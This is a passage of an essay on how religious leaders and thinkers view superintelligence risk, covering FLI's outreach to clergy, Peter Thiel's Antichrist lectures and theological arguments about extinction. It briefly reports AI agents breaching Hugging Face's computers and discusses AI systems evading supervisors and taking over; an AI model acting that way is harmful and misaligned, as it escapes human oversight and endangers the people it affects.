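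FLI seems to have had much more influence over the few sentences that call for a ban than over what religious people otherwise say about AI. If it was trying to dictate a message, it had little success. It published Chaudhary, who thinks AGI is a fantasy, and Kalman, who would consider some personhood for machines, although the Pro-Human AI Declaration that FLI helped coordinate would ban legal personhood for AI. Jones was a lead writer of a policy draft that leaves out FLI's main demand. The African bishops heard Jones's case and, as far as their own account shows, went on talking about wisdom and Ubuntu.

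FLI has also usually been open about its part. Aliyu began the Kaduna statement by thanking FLI, and the Institute for Security and Technology put FLI's support in the title of its announcement. The copied passage in the interfaith draft is a lapse in this openness. In any case, the Forum is hardly neutral about FLI. G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human* had already publicised an FLI conference in New Orleans, and by June 2026 the Forum had joined the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

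Participants have mostly explained why religion belongs in the debate rather than addressing the objection. Jones told the June seminar that religions have thought about morality far longer than AI companies have, and that the industry has invited a religious reply by talking of digital gods. Fadahunsi's complaint about the national strategy suggests that Nigerian clergy took part partly because FLI offered them a hearing when their own government had not. Kalman came closest to the objection when he observed that AI safety groups and AI companies now both seek out religious voices, and cautioned that this doesn't guarantee religion a constructive role.

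Anthropic has courted religious leaders more assertively than its rivals, at least in public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Brian Boyd, FLI's liaison with American religious groups, told the newspaper that there was "some aspect of PR" in the industry's outreach, though he also thought the companies were belatedly recognising a moral obligation. FLI doesn't sell chatbots, but it also benefits from religious allies, because a demand for a ban sounds less like the view of a few worried scientists when imams or bishops support it.

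There is much less about extinction that FLI could have influenced. None of its religious partners in Abuja, Kaduna, Nairobi or Haridwar made extinction a main concern, and the four guest essays don't argue that AI is likely to kill everyone. Scammell did mention extinction, on a panel with Jones, but Katir and Hershock raised it on other platforms. Katir trusts the gods to prevent it, and Hershock hopes to turn the danger into an opportunity.

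## End-times readings of AI, for and against restraint

Katir trusts the gods to steer humanity away from catastrophe. Many Christians expect a catastrophe, because they believe the Bible foretells tyranny and disaster before Christ returns. Some now look for AI in those prophecies, but they disagree about its role. A Baptist pastor in South Carolina thinks AI will be useful to the final tyrant. Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor, thinks the tyrant is more likely to gain power by promising to protect people from AI.

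### The biblical texts

In Revelation 13, John sees a beast rise from the sea and gain power over every nation. A second beast has people make an image of the first. The image speaks, and anyone who refuses to worship it must die. Nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark. John's first readers probably thought of Roman emperors and their statues, but modern readers can easily connect the speaking image with chatbots and the control of every purchase with digital surveillance.

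The word "Antichrist" comes from the letters of John, which warn that many antichrists have already appeared. *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in *First Things*, describes how early Christian writers such as Hippolytus and Origen identified the Antichrist with a king in the Book of Daniel, the "little horn" who rules the world's powers for three and a half years. Christians have also connected him with Paul's "man of sin" and with the beast. The familiar picture of one last world ruler combines several texts, and Christians disagree about whether they belong together.

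In 1 Thessalonians 5, Paul warns Christians against complacency, writing that people will be saying "Peace and safety" when sudden destruction comes. He doesn't mention an Antichrist there or specify who promises peace and safety.

None of these passages predicts human extinction. Wars and plagues kill a great many people in Revelation, but the beast rules over living subjects, and some people are still alive when Christ returns.

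### A sermon in South Carolina

The Wall Street Journal column that Mint republished in October 2026 describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, who is 74 and leads a Baptist church of about 150 people in Orangeburg. "AI wants to be God," he told the congregation. He said he now hears more anxiety about AI than he has heard about anything else in about fifty years of preaching, including wars and the economy. He connected AI's surveillance powers with Revelation.

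Hutchinson's sermon was about tyranny rather than loss of control, although "AI wants to be God" sounds like a warning about a machine with its own ambitions. He described the danger of people misusing a powerful tool, and a ruler who watched everyone through AI would have to control it.

A Christian who shares this reading could resist by campaigning against surveillance or superintelligence, withdraw by refusing to use AI, or accept that God has foretold the end and concentrate on preparing people for it. Hutchinson is closest to acceptance. He hopes AI will cure diseases, and he agrees with President Trump that America shouldn't slow down and let China get ahead. He believes in the rapture, when Christ will take believers from the earth. He said the future he expects doesn't scare him, but it bothers him "for the other people that aren't ready".

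His position is less contradictory than it looks. If God has fixed the end of history, no law can postpone it, and a pastor's most urgent job is to save souls. But it is still strange to want your country to hurry to build something you expect a tyrant to use, and belief in prophecy doesn't require it. A Christian who is certain that the beast will come can still refuse to help equip him, just as people who know they will die still call a doctor.

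Hutchinson also thinks that the more people hear others "projecting doom and despair", the more they conclude that the preacher and the Bible must be right. If he is right, scientists' warnings about AI may lead some churchgoers to repent rather than seek a ban. But the column gives no evidence of how many other pastors preach as he does. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told the same columnist that churches are good at helping frightened people campaign for the common good, which would lead to resistance instead.

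### Thiel's argument

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and funded JD Vance's Senate campaign. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, an idea he had been working on for some time. Journalists soon obtained recordings. *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (2025) quotes him proposing that anyone who discusses existential risk should also consider "another type of a bad singularity", a totalitarian world state.

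His essays, interviews and lectures together make roughly this argument:

1. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and runaway AI are real dangers, and people are very frightened of them.
2. The usual political answer is some form of world government, because a danger that can start anywhere has to be controlled everywhere.
3. A government able to control science everywhere would have no rivals and leave people nowhere to escape to, so it could easily become a permanent tyranny.
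4. It would also hold back new technology, without which society stagnates.
5. Christians should expect the last tyrant to promise peace and safety.

Peter Thiel concludes that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe. In his view, people who campaign for worldwide limits on AI are therefore helping to prepare the Antichrist's rule, even if they mean well. He calls them "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*.

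The second step is Thiel's solution to what he considers a plot hole in older novels about the Antichrist. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II*, from an interview for the Hoover Institution, he complains that the villain in these books just gives hypnotic speeches until everyone submits. He thinks fear of the bomb has provided a better explanation since 1945. He and Wolfe cite *One World or None*, a 1946 film whose narrator calls worldwide control of atomic energy a choice between life and death. Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, quotes Thiel's present-day version: "You talk about existential risk nonstop, and this is what you need to regulate."

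The fourth step explains why AI matters so much to Thiel. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views on a forum for effective altruists, reports that he considers AI the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. On this view, stopping AI would mean stopping progress in general. SpaceDaily reported that in his first San Francisco lecture he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Thiel once funded Yudkowsky's work, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

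Much of this argument does not depend on the Bible. A world tyranny that nobody could overthrow would be an existential risk even if everyone survived it. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found the lectures "surprisingly libertarian", and a secular libertarian could accept the first four steps. Campaigners for a ban should answer Thiel. The 2025 appeal to Pope Leo asked for an international institution with enforcement powers but did not explain who would restrain it if it abused them.

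### Problems with the argument

The history that Thiel and Wolfe tell is evidence against the second step. In 1946 many serious people believed that the choice was between world government and nuclear war. Eighty years later the world has had neither, and the governments that signed nuclear treaties are still independent. An agreement not to build one kind of machine is much closer to those treaties than to a world state. Thiel and Wolfe answer the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" with "Neither", and hope for "new miracles, new technologies" and a narrow third way. A limited treaty on superintelligence could be part of that third way, but they don't consider it.

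Thiel also worries about a tyrant who restricts AI but says much less about one who owns it, a danger that Hutchinson noticed. Yet Thiel and Wolfe argue in their first *First Things* essay that world conquest is hard to imagine without advanced technology. They read Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a 1626 story about an island run by scientists, as a disguised account of the Antichrist, who will use the island's planes and submarines to take over the world. A superintelligence that obeyed him would be far more useful than these machines. Anyone who fears a permanent world tyranny therefore has reason both to prohibit superintelligence and to distrust the prohibition.

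Thiel and Wolfe also use the example of *Watchmen*, a 1980s comic in which a billionaire stages a fake alien attack that kills millions of people in New York, and the terrified superpowers form a world government. They take this as a lesson in how rulers gain power through fear. The example has a different weakness, because the comic's aliens were a hoax, whereas Thiel accepts that some technological dangers are real. People would still need a vaccine against a real disease even if a tyrant exploited their fear of it.

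WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, an evangelical defence of Thiel, argues that people fear Armageddon "too much" and the Antichrist "too little", and that this explains why Thiel hesitated when a New York Times columnist asked whether he wanted the human race to survive. That may well be the right balance, but judging it requires some estimate of both dangers, which neither Thiel nor the article offers. The disagreement therefore still depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

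Campaigners such as Moore and the Future of Life Institute want to stop superintelligence but welcome other AI tools, so "Luddite" is also a poor description of them.

Thiel's argument also serves his own interests. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), by Fortune's business editor, observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. SpaceDaily's report of the lectures supports this: Thiel complained that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money" and treated tax treaties and financial surveillance as early signs of world government. His financial interest doesn't make his conclusion false, and Lichtenberg accepts that his faith may be sincere. Lichtenberg's better objection is that Thiel's language ends the discussion, because people can negotiate over a badly designed rule but hardly over whether one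 side is serving the Antichrist.

### The Rome lectures and the Catholic replies

Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in mid-March 2026. Limbu (2026), in *Peter Thiel brings Antichrist lectures to Rome*, reports that guests learned the venue, the Palazzo Orsini Taverna, only on the morning of the first lecture. An Italian cultural association organised the series with the Cluny Institute, an American group. The Angelicum, the university where the future Pope Leo wrote his thesis, denied early reports that it would host the series. According to CP24's *Peter Thiel's secret lectures on Antichrist in Rome spark debate* (2026), the Catholic University of America denied any sponsorship but acknowledged having "incubated" the Cluny project.

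One of the sharpest replies came from Paolo Benanti, who had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence five months earlier. nss magazine quotes his essay for Le Grand Continent, in which he describes Thiel's career as "a prolonged act of heresy against the liberal consensus" and a challenge to the foundations of civil life. The charge is more political than theological, and Thiel would probably accept it. Thiel later joked about a priest who had wondered in public whether to burn him at the stake, and quoted Benanti's phrase.

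Massimo Faggioli, a church historian at Trinity College Dublin, made a more religious objection. He told RTÉ that in theology the Antichrist is a figure or power that stops the coming of God's kingdom, but for Thiel it is whatever tries to stop technological progress. Faggioli thinks this is idolatry because it puts technology in God's place. The charge is only partly fair, because Thiel and Wolfe criticise Bacon for wanting science to replace God. But their essay ends with the Christian praying for miracles and technologies together, and they never ask whether God might want people to leave some technology unbuilt.

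The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro objects to Thiel's whole way of reading prophecy. In a French text published by Astrid, an Italian research foundation, he argues that Thiel reduces all of Christian history to a choice between two options, framed to fit a conclusion he had already reached. Thiel claims no interest in "the day and the hour" of the end, but wants to know whether the world is in the week, month or century before it. Spadaro says this turns the last things into a political timetable. His criticism also applies to Hutchinson, and past attempts at such timetables support it. Thiel and Wolfe themselves list earlier candidates for the Antichrist, including Nero, Muhammad, several popes, Napoleon and Franklin Roosevelt. Followers of the medieval abbot Joachim of Fiore expected the Antichrist in 1260.

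Thiel answered his critics in July with First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist*, again written with Wolfe. They claim Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times but said so openly only in old age. They also suggest he was suspicious of Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted the religions to agree on a shared ethic for the sake of world peace. By that standard, the multi-religious signings of the Rome Call for AI Ethics would also look suspicious. Farrow (2026), in *Corrupting the Katechon*, rejected their opening claim that nobody else is discussing the Antichrist. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argued that they had misunderstood Benedict, while VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* found their evidence about him convincing.

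Press accounts made the July essay sound more political than it is. The essay mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and does not discuss regulating it, although Lichtenberg presents it as an attack on AI regulation. Baptist News Global's *Tech billionaire Peter Thiel takes on popes, delves into end-times theology* (2026) reported that Thiel had insinuated that Pope Francis was an Antichrist figure. The essay raises the question of whether Benedict thought Francis was one, but settles on Küng. It does not name Leo, although Baptist News Global reports that Thiel accused Leo elsewhere of being a Chinese communist agent.

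Both Thiel and Benedict drew on *A Short Story of the Antichrist* (1900) by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. Solovyov's villain is a charming humanitarian who brings peace, which suits Thiel's case, but Lichtenberg points out that the ending suits it less well. The Antichrist wins over most Christians by offering each church something it has always wanted, until an Orthodox elder asks what he believes about Christ and he cannot answer. Solovyov's test is therefore whether a ruler acknowledges Christ. Christians could sign an AI treaty without failing that test, because signing would not require them to deny Christ.

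### Andreessen and the pope

Marc Andreessen, another billionaire investor, opposes restraint for secular reasons. In a November 2025 post on X, Pope Leo called on everyone who builds AI to "cultivate moral discernment" and to develop systems that reflect justice and reverence for life. He also described invention as a way of taking part in God's creation. Clarence-Smith reports in *The first American pope has emerged as one of the most lucid* that Andreessen replied with a meme of an interviewer raising her eyebrows at the actress Sydney Sweeney. He deleted it after many people complained.

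Andreessen's meme gave no argument, but he had already claimed in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI down "will cost lives". If AI would cure a disease in 2030, delaying the cure until 2035 would mean five more years of deaths. This is a serious point about medical AI, and Leo did not dispute it in his message, which asked for conscience and not for a slowdown. The argument is weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, because companies could still build medical tools. If superintelligence would produce cures faster, the lives saved have to be weighed against the chance that it kills everyone. Andreessen, like Thiel, has money at stake, since his firm has invested in OpenAI and Mistral AI.

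Thiel and Andreessen both oppose calls to restrain AI, but for different reasons. Thiel fears a particular kind of ruler, so he could in principle accept a limit on AI that gave nobody too much power. Andreessen objects to any slowdown, whoever imposes it.

### Superintelligence as a religion

Some people dismiss the debate as a religion in disguise. Woodward (2026), in *Building God, Fearing Doom*, introduces a Religion News Service podcast on the "theology of sorts" that has developed in Silicon Valley. Some believers expect AI to cure disease and even defeat death, while others expect it to end civilisation. Both views include a coming event that will decide everyone's fate, a small group who saw it early, and a choice between salvation and doom.

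The comparison helps explain why pastors recognise the story at once. Like their own, it has a maker who creates something in his image, and the creation rebels. It also helps explain why optimists and pessimists in the industry often seem closer to each other than to anyone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology. And it gives outsiders a reason to be careful, because movements that expect the end of the world have often survived failed predictions by moving the date. Anyone who forecasts an AI catastrophe should be willing to state in advance what would change their mind.

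Treating AI as a god could also make it more dangerous. In the autumn of 2026, Sam Altman wrote that he was uncomfortable with people "trying to ascribe religious force" to AI models, and he called this a safety issue. He wrote this after The New York Times reported that Anthropic had lobbied the Vatican, without success, to change its views on whether AI could be conscious. Altman's company competes with Anthropic, but his concern is reasonable. People who revere a system will be slower to overrule it or switch it off, and a passive loss of control might begin that way.

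People's religious motives for fearing or welcoming superintelligence don't settle whether the risk is real. Some may fear it because they miss the Last Judgement, and others may welcome it because they miss heaven, but neither motive is evidence of what a badly aligned system would do. Religious language has also been used to describe real dangers. After Hiroshima, as the Wall Street Journal's columnist recalls, The New York Times borrowed from the Old Testament to say that the bomb had "sowed the whirlwind".

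Hutchinson's belief in the rapture and Yudkowsky's belief in an AI catastrophe also have different grounds. Hutchinson relies on revelation, which no experiment could confirm or refute. The extinction argument depends partly on claims that researchers can test, such as whether AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend or evade the people supervising them. The attack on Hugging Face made the second claim more believable, and better results from safety research could make both less believable. But nobody can safely test the argument's last step, that a system people cannot control would kill everyone, so anyone who is certain about it goes beyond the evidence.

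## Theological reasons for and against concern about extinction

Nobody can yet prove or rule out that superintelligence would kill everyone, so believers have to decide what to do without knowing. Five religious arguments recur in the debate, based on the image of God, idolatry, the soul, providence, and the conflict between fear and faith. The arguments from the soul and from providence, if sound, would make extinction very unlikely. The other three concern how people should act or feel, however likely extinction is.

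Some Christians doubt the danger for non-theological reasons. *AI takeover*, an article in the British newspaper Evangelicals Now, collected the views of five Christian scientists and ministers in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and Dario Amodei's proposal to pace AI. Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that called for caution just as their finances looked shaky. John Wyatt, of the AI Christian Partnership, thought human extinction "seems overblown" but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people.

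Merrifield's suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the warnings are wrong. He noted himself that people outside the companies had urged caution for years. In his quoted remarks, Wyatt gives no reason to think extinction is unlikely. Nothing either man said depends on belief in God.

### The image of God and stewardship

In Genesis, God makes humans in his image and gives them dominion over the earth. Many Christians understand this dominion as stewardship, the care of something that belongs to someone else. A steward may not give away what the owner entrusted to him, or ruin it for those who come after. On this argument, people may not build a system that nobody could control, because they would be giving away the rule of the earth and might leave no one to inherit it.

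The strength of this argument depends on what the image of God is. Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that research on evolution and the mind has made it harder to regard humans as distinctive. Theologians have therefore moved away from locating the image in something humans possess, such as reason, and towards a role or a relationship. Noreen Herzfeld, a computer scientist turned theologian, describes a similar shift from intellect to relationship in The UpWords Podcast's *What Does It Mean to Be Human in the Age of AI?*

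If the image of God is reason, a machine that reasons better than people would be awkward for theology, but it isn't obvious why building one would be wrong. If the image is a relationship with God and other people, no machine could take it away while people survived. The argument against building superintelligence is strongest if the image is a mandate to rule, because a system that ran the world would be doing the job that makes humans God's image.

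Even then, a ruler can delegate authority and still rule, as a king does when he appoints a governor he can dismiss. People would likewise still rule over a superintelligence that they could correct and switch off, so stewardship would forbid only its misuse. The argument therefore supports a prohibition only if people can't control a superintelligence, and Genesis doesn't settle whether they can.

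Stewardship can also be a reason to build AI. In Jesus's parable of the talents, the master punishes the servant who buries his money to keep it safe. An article on nuclear power from the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christians in science, similarly argues that God's gifts are there for people to use responsibly, and that the existence of nuclear bombs is no reason to give up the benefits of nuclear energy. This argument is fair for medical AI but weaker for superintelligence, because the servants who traded risked only the money in their care, not the master's whole estate.

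### What people owe to future generations

The philosopher Stefan Riedener makes the most careful theological case for preventing extinction in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021). He begins with a calculation that effective altruists often use. If ten billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a hundred years, 100 million billion people will live in that time. Raising the chance of that future by a millionth of a percentage point would then add a billion lives on average.

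Many Christians distrust such calculations. Riedener bases his own argument instead on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who thought that people's natural inclinations, including the inclination to have and raise children, reveal God's plan for them. On this view, individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If humans wiped themselves out, they would collectively fail in that duty, completely and permanently. They would also destroy the only bodily creatures able to know God.

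Riedener concludes that the duty to avoid causing extinction resembles the duty not to kill more than the duty to give to charity. A company therefore couldn't make up for creating a risk of extinction by donating to the poor. The duty also doesn't weaken with distance in time, since an action that will kill someone in a thousand years is presumably as wrong as one that will kill someone next month.

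Under Aquinas's doctrine of double effect, a person who means well may accept a bad side effect only if the good is in proportion to the harm and there is no safer way to achieve it. Riedener compares people who ignore extinction risks to a driver who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a meeting. By this test, a company that promised cures would have to show that it needed superintelligence to find them. The same ethics also limits what people may do to prevent extinction. For example, they may not kill an innocent scientist, even if his death would make everyone else safer.

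Riedener sets aside cases in which another intelligence replaces humanity, which might include an AI takeover. He asks, without answering, whether the universe would then lose its most valuable part or gain "a more perfect form of reason". His argument from natural law would still apply, because humans would have ended their own species. His argument from human value is less secure, because Aquinas bases human dignity on an intellect that can know God, and someone might claim that a superintelligence had a better intellect.

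In *God, Humanity and AI*, an article republished on a Seventh-day Adventist news site, Jones (2025) worries about what happens if people reject the idea that humans are made in the image of God. In that case, he asks, "why prioritise humans at all?" He cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who is open to a "successor species" replacing humans. William Jones is very probably the Will Jones who leads the Future of Life Institute's work with religions, since he relies on several of the institute's publications and praises coalitions it supported. Riedener, however, thinks people can believe in the special value of humanity without believing in God.

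Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian at Villanova University, would object to part of this argument. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar*, she said she doesn't regard present-day humans as "the final end of evolution" and considers people already posthuman in many ways. Her view is hard to reconcile with Pope Leo's insistence that humanity must never be surpassed. But the sudden death of everyone would not be evolution in her sense. She hopes people will grow together into something more, with technology as part of them, and she asks what about humans is worth preserving.

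### Idolatry and pride

Benanti's objection to a machine as "a master" would apply even if the machine were safe, and so would the objection that building superintelligence is idolatry. On the second view, only God deserves people's ultimate trust, and it would be wrong to make a rival god by building something expected to know everything, solve every problem and perhaps defeat death.

Proof that people could control a superintelligence would not answer this objection, which is about worship rather than safety. The idolatry argument therefore supports a permanent ban, while the safety argument supports one that ends when the danger does, like the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence. People who hold either view could sign the Statement today, but they would disagree about lifting the ban once its conditions were met.

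Jones has evidence that some people in the industry think in religious terms. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer, founded a church to worship superintelligence, and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson has said, "We will create God in our own image." Jones calls transhumanism a pseudo-religion. Yet he proposes licensing, safety standards and liability as public policy, which fit poorly with treating superintelligence as an idol.

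The weakest premise is that making a godlike machine is already idolatry. The bronze serpent in the Bible is a counterexample. God tells Moses to make it so that Israelites bitten by snakes can look at it and live. Centuries later, King Hezekiah breaks it to pieces because people are burning incense to it. Moses did nothing wrong in making it, and the idolatry began when people worshipped it. *When AI Promises Salvation, Christians Should Pay Attention*, a column in The Dallas Express, similarly argues that technology isn't inherently evil and that people commit idolatry when they look to it for salvation or ultimate hope.

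If that is right, the argument counts against Levandowski's church but not against a laboratory trying to cure cancer. It would support self-discipline and preaching more than a law. Unlike the bronze serpent that Hezekiah broke, however, a superintelligence that had escaped control could not be destroyed, so a believer who expects people to worship such a machine has an extra reason not to let anyone build it.

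In Jewish law, saving a life takes precedence over nearly every commandment, but idolatry is one of three sins that a person should die rather than commit. If building superintelligence were idolatry, the promise of life-saving cures could not justify it. However, the rule is about worship, and a rabbi would need a further argument to extend it to engineering.

The related charge of pride is common among the British evangelicals. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, told Evangelicals Now that people have used technology since Babel to seek fame, fortune and "security outside God". Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, also compared the race to build AI to Babel. Anisin (2025) argues in *The Humility Problem and Imminent Ascension of Artificial Intelligence* that the danger from AI will grow if people don't reflect on their spiritual failings.

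The argument from pride supports a different policy from the argument from idolatry. On Riedener's reading of Aquinas, proud people reach for powers beyond their proper limits, and the power to decide who lives and dies belongs to God. If a technology killed everyone because its makers couldn't control it, they would have greatly overestimated their own mastery. They would not have made that mistake if they could control it, so this form of the argument supports a ban only while control is in doubt.

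### The soul

People often dismiss the danger by pointing out what machines lack. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only a being with a soul, or at least a living mind, can truly understand anything.
2. Machines have neither.
3. Something that can't understand can't surpass or overpower people who can.
4. So no machine can surpass people or threaten their survival.

In paragraph 99 of his encyclical, Pope Leo accepts something like the first two steps, but he doesn't draw the conclusion. The column in The Dallas Express says that AI has no soul and "cannot truly rebel against God in a spiritual sense". David Watts, a biophysicist quoted by Evangelicals Now, calls the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview".

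A believer can accept the first two steps and still reject the third. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move with the best score. It doesn't know that it is playing a game, doesn't want to win and feels nothing when it does. The world's best player still loses to it, even if he is right that he understands chess and the program doesn't.

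Chess is a small, closed world with fixed rules, but the attack on Hugging Face took place on a real company's computers. The company's security was breached whether or not the agents understood what they were doing or "rebelled" in any spiritual sense. A system is dangerous if it steers events towards a result that is bad for people and is better at steering than the people trying to stop it. It can meet both conditions without a soul or any inner experience.

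The lack of a soul could even make a capable machine more frightening. A human tyrant may lose his nerve or feel pity, and people can appeal to his conscience, but they couldn't appeal to a machine that has none. In the Council on Foreign Relations webinar, Herzfeld argues that humans must stay involved in decisions about war because machines can't answer for what they do, and AI can speed up fighting until people no longer have time to take part. Her argument relies on machines not being moral agents, and it supports rules about who makes decisions.

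The theologian Ted Peters offers better reasons for doubt in *Cybertheology and the Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Superintelligence* (2024). He treats the pursuit of goals as a key attribute of intelligence, and finds it even in simple organisms that seek food and avoid harm. This makes souls less relevant, since few theologians would say a bacterium has a rational soul. He also cites the writer Erik Larson, who says nobody has a theory of how data processing would become general intelligence, and the AI researcher Mounir Shita, who compares expecting this to "sprinkling a little magic" on algorithms.

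These objections are about what machines can do, so evidence can count for or against them. Since Peters wrote, AI agents have learned to do much longer tasks, and they did so without the theory that Larson found missing. This shows that engineers can make progress without first agreeing on what intelligence is, though it doesn't show that superintelligence will follow.

Watts also argues that robots need electricity and humans don't, since people survived for thousands of years without it. But eight billion people now depend on electricity for much of their food and clean water, and a system able to plan would presumably protect its power supply. Watts expects rival superintelligences to form factions and destroy one another. Such a war might destroy them all, but it would also endanger the people living where it was fought.

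### Providence

The argument from providence is the most distinctly religious reason for calm. Twelve days after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, the editors of the Jesuit magazine America (1945) declared that "it is not given to man to destroy mankind". God had brought the human race into being, they wrote, and his providence would decide when its time on earth ended. Set out in steps, the argument is:

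1. God has promised that humanity will survive until he brings history to its end.
2. God keeps his promises.
3. So no human invention, including AI, can end humanity first.
4. So people don't need to take special measures against extinction.

The passage usually cited for the first step is Genesis 9:11, where God promises after the flood that floodwaters will never again destroy all life. That promise covers only floods, so it doesn't rule out people destroying themselves by other means. Riedener adds that the Bible has more passages about a grim end than about a boundless future.

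The promised return of Christ is a stronger reason not to worry about extinction. In *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, part of an exchange on a forum for effective altruists, a Catholic priest studying for a doctorate at Durham University argues that humanity could fail in its calling, just as a person can. He draws on recent scholarship that holds that God has not fixed the date of the end and that it depends partly on what people do. Early Christian writers seem to have thought so too, since Tertullian prayed for the end to be delayed. The priest sees no reason to assume that Christ would return when a man-made disaster struck, as if the end of history were a "safety net".

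A reader who had left the Catholic faith thought the possibility of human extinction contradicted Christianity. The creeds say that Christ will judge "the living and the dead", and Paul expects some believers to be alive to meet him, so the reader argued that people must still be alive when Christ returns. The priest replied that theologians already reconcile providence with the freedom of individuals to lose their salvation. The reader answered that scripture says some individuals will be lost, but never says the whole species will be.

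The reader probably has the stronger argument about the texts. But even if he is right, the promise would rule out only extinction in the strict sense, not a catastrophe almost as terrible. If an AI system killed eight billion people and left a few hundred alive in a remote valley, there would still be someone to meet Christ.

The fourth step, from God's promise to human inaction, is weaker still. Another reader observed that he had been certain he would finish his comment, and that he finished it by writing it. In the same way, God could keep humanity alive through people who refuse to build dangerous machines. Riedener compares extinction with road accidents. Christians may believe that every accident is somehow part of God's plan, but they still have to check their brakes. In a well-known saying of Muhammad, belief in a divine decree is likewise no excuse for carelessness. When a man asked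 whether to tie up his camel or leave it loose and trust in God, the Prophet told him to tie it and trust in God.

### The precedent of nuclear war

Christians had the same argument about nuclear weapons long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and many rejected the confidence of America's editors. An article from the time of the bombings, reprinted by Church Times, warned that human society could now destroy itself and a vast proportion of all life, and called for the bomb to be outlawed. In December 1946 the Archbishop of York said that humanity was in greater danger of extinction than at any time since the first humans appeared, according to the newspaper report *Deadliness of Weapon*. A church committee acting for 155 member churches in 44 countries responded to the hydrogen bomb by warning of "world suicide". Its statement, in Life and Work, asked every statesman, scientist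 and citizen to consider what he must do to prevent it.

Even *America*'s editors did not recommend doing nothing, and went straight on to say that people could turn their God-given skill to "ruin, destruction and chaos". Richard Fagley attacked a different kind of complacency in *The Atomic Bomb and the Crisis of Man*, an essay from the beginning of the atomic age that the magazine *Providence* later reprinted (Fagley, 2020). He thought it naive to expect science to control the bomb by inventing counter-weapons, because a race between bombs and defences would end with "the end of man on this earth". His objection could also apply to Yann LeCun's hope that countermeasures will keep pace with dangerous AI.

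In *Theology and Nuclear Weapons* (1983), the Anglican bishop John Austin Baker describes letters he received from believers who were sure that God was in control. Some expected a miracle to prevent nuclear war, others thought a war would be God's will, and others were confident that God would protect a country that disarmed. Baker saw that all of them could feel secure whatever their government did. He believed that God's providence works partly through human decisions, so people can't work out from the doctrine which decision to take.

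Baker also rejected the link between extinction and the end of the world in scripture. He argued that the biblical writers meant the end of the whole universe, and that it was "ever so slightly megalomaniac" to identify that with damage to one small planet. If he is right, no one can look to prophecies of the end for reassurance about human survival. According to *Theology for a Nuclear Age, Forty Years On*, the Harvard theologian Gordon Kaufman thought that belief in guaranteed preservation stopped people from taking full responsibility for the danger.

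Wigg-Stevenson (2022), in *Will History End in Nuclear War?*, objects to every available answer. He argues that treating nuclear war as the end God foretold makes sin part of God's plan, that trusting God to prevent it "turns testing God into a survival strategy", and that Kaufman's view that humans are on their own abandons Christian hope. Yet he ends up combining all three: God won't allow extinction, people must do everything to prevent it, and if it happened it would be both God's judgment and their own fault. This is hard to defend logically, because he also says that such a war "definitely could" happen. He admits that he has no satisfactory theory, but he clearly wants to abolish nuclear weapons.

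*Christianity & Existential Risk*, a post on a Christian blog, argues that because Christians cared about preventing nuclear destruction, they should also care about unfriendly AI unless there is a relevant difference. One large difference is that everybody knows what a nuclear bomb does, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. But this affects how likely the disaster is, not whether God would permit it. A Christian who thinks nuclear weapons could end humanity can't consistently say that providence rules out the same result from AI, but can still say that the evidence for the nuclear danger is better.

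### Hope and fear

Stuart Blanch, then Archbishop of York, told the Church of England's synod in 1983 that "fear and faith cannot live together in the same heart and mind". If that is true, dread of extinction looks like a failure of faith. Christians trust that nothing can defeat God's love, so they have no cause for dread and should not dread superintelligence.

Baker agreed with Blanch but thought the point was about how people decide. Fear can distort judgment, so they should work out what is right without being driven by it. A surgeon can stay calm during an operation while knowing that the patient is ill. The American Scientific Affiliation's article on nuclear power draws a similar distinction when it says that "fear paralyzes, but faith activates". The argument therefore rules out panic and despair, but not concern.

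*Could AI Soon Threaten Humanity?*, a Christian blog post from spring 2025, combines concern about extinction with trust in God. It summarises *AI 2027*, a forecast with one possible ending in which AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. The writer quotes Proverbs, where the prudent person "sees danger and takes refuge", and urges Christians to learn about AI and join the public debate. He then quotes Paul's assurance in Romans 8 that no power can separate believers from the love of God, and adds superintelligent AI to the list of powers. A few weeks later he welcomed an argument that the forecast was too pessimistic as "good news all round", so his trust had not made him indifferent to the evidence.

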